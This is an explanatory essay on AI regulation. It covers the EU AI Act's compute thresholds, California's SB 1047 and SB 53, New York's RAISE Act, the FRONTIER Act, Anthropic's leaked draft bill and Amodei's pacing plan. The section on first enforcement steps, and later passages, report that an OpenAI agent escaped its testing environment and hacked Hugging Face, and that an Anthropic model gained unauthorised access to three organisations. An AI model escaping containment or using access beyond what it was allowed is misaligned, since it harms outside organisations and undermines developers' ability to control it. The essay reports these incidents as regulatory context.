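Chatbots have changed the most. ELIZA, a program from 1966, matched keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. Current chatbots can give specific advice that people may act on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot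 was part of the airline's website.

The three older uses are easier to regulate because a bank, a hospital or an airline chooses to offer the service and can be held responsible for it. With a personal agent, one model can translate a lender's letter, question the lender's chatbot and apply for the loan in a few minutes. Existing law covers the lender at every step but has few rules for the company that built the agent.

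## The EU AI Act: from listed uses to general-purpose models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that build general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included no such duties when it proposed the Act in April 2021. Nearly every duty in the proposal depended on what an AI system was for.

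### Bans and lists in the 2021 proposal

The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists three risk levels, and the proposal added no new duties for uses outside them.

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities | Ban |
| High | Ranking job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, checks before sale |
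| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved |

Two annexes defined which AI systems were high-risk. One listed existing safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices, and covered AI used as a safety component in those products. The other listed uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, credit, policing and migration. The Commission could add uses within those areas without a new law.

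A system's risk level depended on its intended purpose, which its provider had to state. A program for ranking job applicants would be high-risk, while a similar program for ranking recipes would bring no new duties. The technique made little difference. The proposal's definition of AI included statistical methods, so the law would have covered a credit score based on regression as well as one from a neural network. The European Parliament's summary called this definition a "single future-proof definition of AI".

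### Why ChatGPT did not fit

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, clearly counted as AI under the proposal. But the model behind it could rank job applicants, mark essays or suggest a recipe, and OpenAI didn't offer it specifically for any of these uses.

The proposal left regulators two poor ways to treat a general-purpose model. If they went by its intended purpose, it would not be high-risk, and the duties would fall on whichever company turned it into a hiring tool. That company could not inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model. If regulators instead counted everything the model could do, it would be high-risk in several areas at once, and OpenAI would have to meet the standards for policing software before offering it even for harmless uses such as finding recipes. The Stanford panel had described much the same problem with software components in 2016.

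Some lawmakers had noticed the gap before ChatGPT launched. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. Its text would already have applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out how. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have directly required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

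### The objections of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they instead proposed codes of conduct and model cards, which are short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first.

The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself, because the risks come from applications. They also feared that untested rules would hold back European developers trying to catch up with American ones. Two of those developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, opposed strict rules for models.

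The argument about applications had the usual weakness of use-based rules, which leave the duties for general-purpose models with companies that did not build them. The worry about European companies was stronger, because testing and paperwork cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one.

On 9 December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that gave every developer of a general-purpose model fairly light duties and only developers of the most advanced models heavy ones. The negotiators set the threshold for the heavy duties at 10^25 training operations, which few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably crossed. The compromise kept codes as a way for developers to show that they were meeting binding duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

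### What counts as a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is a much lower standard than the one for general AI, because the model doesn't have to match people at any of them.

Nobody can list every task that a general-purpose model should do, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler, indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general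 purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
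- Publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

### Systemic risk and the code of practice

Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training used less. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

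Once a developer expects a model to cross the computing threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. This is often before training starts, because developers plan their computing in advance. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

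The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so lawmakers don't have to define general AI or predict when it will arrive. But if a leading model in 2026 can help someone make a pathogen, a new model with the same ability in 2028 would be just as dangerous, and its developer could argue that it was not among the most advanced.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work.

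The code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it should tell the AI Office how it intends to meet them.

### Which models cross the line

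For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the 6.

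| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 111 billion | 15 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | On the line |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The models in the top two rows are the Commission's examples. The 0.6-billion-parameter model passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and the 3.8-billion-parameter model does not, because the smaller one was trained on far more text. More training text also lowers the size at which a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, from 111 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens of text to about 46 billion with 36 trillion.

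The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the threshold, but with the correct number, 37 billion, it gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

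Estimates may also be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had actually exceeded the threshold.

### Why the threshold goes out of date

DeepSeek-V3 came close to the leading American models of its time on many benchmarks, although its training compute was well below the threshold. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models this amount halves about every eight months. If that rate has held for the three years since the compromise, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would now take about 4.4 × 10^23 (4.5 halvings). The estimate is rough, but even at half that rate the requirement would have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level.

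Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes the measure even less reliable. The small model's developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large model, but must count the compute used to generate private training data, including data it discards.

The threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses after release. What a model can do depends partly on the harness around it, as seen in GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Adding the compute used after release to the total would hardly help, though. If 10,000 agents each ran a model with 100 billion parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second for 88 hours, the length of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, they would use about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter per token. That is only 0.3 percent of the threshold. Work on that scale can greatly extend what a model achieves while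 using little compute compared with training.

More and more ordinary models are passing the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would exempt models that no longer stand out, but it would also exempt more of the models that are dangerous despite being trained with little compute, so no single number can solve both problems.

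Criteria based on what models can do would be better than a compute threshold. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year and postponed work on criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

### Why the Act leaves cars to vehicle law

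The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in some products, such as medical devices. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to AI in cars, aircraft, trains and ships, which are on a separate list. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's own law.

These sectors already had authorities that approve products before sale, and a second set of checks could contradict the first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives a similar reason for aviation, that AI requirements should not interfere with existing authorities and procedures. It also moved machinery to the separate list to avoid overlapping rules.

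This makes sense for cars, because a vehicle authority is better placed than an AI regulator to judge whether a car brakes for a cyclist. But the AI requirements don't bind carmakers until officials write them into vehicle rules.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus also changed the timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
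| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products (originally August 2027) |

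The rules for high-risk uses, the centre of the 2021 proposal, will therefore apply last. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for enforcement. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start.

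The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a company that starts selling a hiring tool before December 2027 can generally go on selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

The new bans deal with general-purpose systems better than the 2021 lists did. They cover any system that is intended to make the prohibited images, and any that can foreseeably and repeatably make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by saying that its image generator has no particular purpose.

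### The first enforcement steps

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and order changes or a recall. It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

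Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to both companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

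Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, which could help a company whose unreleased model caused the harm. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and serious cyberattacks related to a model count as incidents that the provider must report. If the exclusion covers internal testing, the AI Office may have little power over a model at the stage when its developer knows least about it.

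A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it did not appear to have done so, or to have fined any provider under these rules.

### Was the Act future-proof?

Lawmakers could change the Act, which is the case for calling it future-proof. They added the chapter on models before they passed the law, and new bans in 2026. But the timing of ChatGPT was lucky. If OpenAI had released it two years later, the EU would have needed to amend a finished law, and the original had taken more than three years from proposal to adoption. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months, but much of it postponed duties.

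The compute threshold is a better test, because changing it doesn't require a new law. The Commission can adopt a new number, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Article 51 requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Governments and experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, supported a revision in 2025, but the Commission has not made one despite the easy procedure.

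Sceptics are right that compute thresholds age, but only partly right that lists of uses age quickly. The compute threshold started to go out of date as soon as developers found ways to train models with less compute. Hiring, credit and policing still deserve the attention they got in 2021, whatever software people use for them. The list failed because it had no place for a product without a stated use, so it needed to be extended more than replaced.

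The threshold could still be used to decide which developers must report to the AI Office. Tests of each model's abilities could then determine which models face the heavier duties, and the Commission could designate dangerous models below the threshold. That would require far more testing than a unit of 36 people is likely to manage.

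## American laws and bills aimed at future models

California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a milder law a year later, and New York followed. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The main federal proposals in late 2026 were a bipartisan bill, a leaked Anthropic draft and a more demanding plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

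### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Its compute threshold was ten times the EU's. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

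Newsom gave three main reasons in his veto message of 29 September 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do and how they were developing, though he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

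His point about size looked stronger three months later, when DeepSeek-V3 came close to the best American models with far less compute. But that supports covering more models rather than none. The Stanford panel shared his view about use in 2016, but general-purpose models have since weakened it. It is harder to say how much evidence a legislature should wait for, and people were still arguing about that in 2026.

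### What SB 53 requires

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener put both into a new bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

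SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started to. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" and have extra duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

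- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who warn of such risks.

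Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers, and a state department will instead recommend changes each year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law relies mainly on publicity and on holding companies to their own written commitments.

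These duties depend on facts that officials can check, such as training compute and the developer's revenue. Developers must predict what their own models could do, but neither they nor the state must predict when general AI will arrive.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill was closer to SB 1047. The text published by the New York State Senate required large developers to describe how they would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover the possibility that someone could modify the model, run it with more computing resources or combine it with other software. This is a good rule because improving the software around a model can make the same model much more capable.

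Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's idea of catastrophic risk but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. New York's borrowing from SB 53 supports the argument in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter well beyond the state.

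### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts companies into tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the following thresholds, with dollar amounts totaled over the previous 36 months.

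| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

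A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

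The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires revenue as well as spending for both of its higher tiers, so a company that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would avoid the framework, the audit and the verifier. This is a weakness because outsiders know least about laboratories that keep their best models for themselves.

The second weakness is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They would have to consider more efficient training methods, which are usually a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The law would then not cover a new model with that ability, and officials could not change that without Congress.

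The standard for acceptable risk is also questionable. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass easily if it brought $20 billion in benefits. Many people would also want a limit on the risk itself, especially since the company keeps much of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk.

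The act would prevent states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents this limit on states as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Trahan's summary lists the California and New York laws and an Illinois measure as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI.

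The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. Like the vehicle bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is simpler and stricter. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

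### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would assess each laboratory periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

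Much of the draft resembles the FRONTIER Act, but its safeguards are weaker. Evaluators would register with the government rather than earn a licence by showing their independence. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to halt a model (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*). This would protect against officials who act for political reasons, but a court would need time to understand the evidence, and the draft allows intervention only when little time is left. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

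Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply but calls offering such a text as a starting point "a very bad sign" and says it suggests that Anthropic would settle for an unacceptable compromise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

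### Amodei's November plan

Amodei had already called for slower progress in September. In November he set out five principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the principles:

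1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not just before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
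5. An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh compares the second and fifth principles to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model even when no disaster was imminent. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. On both points he now asks for more than his company did in its October draft.

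The fourth principle is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet do this alone and that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

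A wait before using a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each model makes research twice as fast as the one before. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take seven days with the new one, so the company loses seven days. In a 90-day wait, it loses 45. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which AI reaches a dangerous level six generations after self-improvement starts. Under the doubling assumed above, 14-day waits would delay that level by 42 days in total, and 90-day waits by 270 days. Häggström is right that 42 days is too short to matter much. A delay of 270 days might be enough to finish some safety work, but not to write and pass a law.

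Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period and no role for government.

The table compares what sets off the main duties in each law or proposal with the predictions someone has to make.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Prediction required |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute and cost | Whether a model poses an unreasonable risk |
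| SB 53 and RAISE (law) | Training compute and revenue | The developer's own assessment of its model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute, revenue and spending | For an emergency order, whether catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of frontier models | For a court order, whether catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Amodei's plan | Start of training or internal use; measured capability | Whether safeguards match what the model can do |

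Applying any of these rules doesn't require a forecast of when general AI will arrive. But forecasts affect whether legislators think the rules are worth having, especially the waiting period, which would achieve little if self-improvement were decades away.

### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

About 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to respond. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, this one can arise before the public has used a model.

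Experience supports the worry that legislation takes too long. The EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act, and Congress has been debating driverless cars since 2017, while leading AI models now go out of date within months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians with Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. Incidents can speed politicians up, but a law passed after a disaster comes too late for its victims. After an OpenAI agent's hack in July 2026, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

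Experts also think a serious event is fairly likely. In the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035. The median estimate that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

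If-then commitments are the most promising answer to the evidence dilemma. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), for the Carnegie Endowment. A company or government decides now what it will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. People who expect that ability next year and people who think it will never appear can agree on the same rule, because it places little burden on the sceptics if they are right.

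A law about biological weapons might work like this:

1. Every six months, each frontier developer pays for a trial of its strongest model. Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as making a pathogen. Half of them have the model and half have only the internet.
2. If the model raises the success rate by more than five percentage points, the developer must restrict its answers on the subject, check the identity of customers who need them, and protect the model against theft.
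3. The developer can't release the model until an outside tester confirms that the safeguards work.

Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 15 percent with the model. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the developer could argue that the true effect was below the limit. With 400 in each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 14, and the duty clearly applies. Legislators would therefore have to specify the size of the trial or say whether the duty applies when the result is uncertain. If no model ever helped novices, the law would require only the trials.

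In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's limit for weapons capabilities, although it had not confirmed this (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A law could require every company to adopt stricter safeguards when it faces the same uncertainty.

If-then rules fail if the tests miss the ability that should trigger them. A developer may use a poor test harness, and nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. The safeguards must also be ready in time. If protecting a model against theft takes a year, the law needs an earlier warning level at which the company must start work. These problems are serious, but a compute threshold has the same two testing problems and measures danger less directly.

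### The case for concentrating on present uses

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor present the most complete case against special rules for future AI. They expect AI to spread slowly, partly because the riskiest uses already face strict rules. They also think people can keep control of capable systems with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what software may do.

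They argue mainly for resilience instead of restriction. The model is a poor place to stop fraud because it lacks the information to distinguish a persuasive marketing email from a fraudulent one. Email filters, banks and careful employees have more context. Restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would also concentrate power, and the protection would fail as soon as one model leaked. Better defences would help whichever model an attacker used. Under this approach, governments would spend more on protecting computer systems and tracking disease, and less on controlling who may train a model.

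LEAP's forecasters give this view some support. They most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon was in a second group of causes. Only rules on use would deal with an accidental error by software running a power grid, because such an error is not an attack, a crime or an escape from control, and so would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act.

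Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months. AI companies also start using their new models for research almost immediately, and the July hack came from an agent that OpenAI was still testing. Amodei's waiting period therefore applies to the industry where the argument from slow diffusion is weakest.

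The two sides disagree less about California's SB 53 than about powers to block a model. Narayanan and Kapoor support measures that help whatever happens, including transparency and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 consists largely of such measures.

Other critics say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They pointed to exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. A *Nature* editorial that year was titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The argument assumes that concern about one danger leaves less attention for another.

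Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

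This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. It doesn't show whether years of coverage would have the same effect as a few headlines, or whether legislators behave like survey participants. Even if people can worry about two issues at once, legislative committees have limited time to work on them. California suggests that legislators can address both, since Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, aimed partly at protecting children, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The EU is a less reassuring example because its duties for general-purpose models are in force while its rules for hiring and credit are not, although distraction was not the official reason for the delay.

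### Regulatory capture and the race with China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules it can afford and smaller rivals can't. Fixed costs such as audits do burden small firms more, and Anthropic became a public company in November, so it has public shareholders to satisfy. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received unenthusiastically outside the company.

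The details of Amodei's plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period would most hold back whoever had the best model. The FRONTIER Act likewise limits its most expensive duties to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better, because a company can also capture regulation by obtaining a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from the opposite position to Sacks but has a similar worry. He thinks regulation is necessary but that the company winning the race should not be trusted to set its pace.

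Trump objects more broadly. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he added that AI's bad elements needed careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Earlier that month he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

The concern about China has some merit. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait delays a company by 45 days and it trains three major models a year, the waits would use up about four and a half months of that lead each year. To address this, Amodei would combine the waits with tighter controls on chip exports and talks with China. The concern applies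 much less to incident reports and audits, which hardly slow research.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to propose a comprehensive AI law in the new session. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### Has a government restricted a model's release?

LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the EU's new enforcement powers. Others expected it later because they thought that companies would hold back voluntarily and that governments usually regulate use after release.

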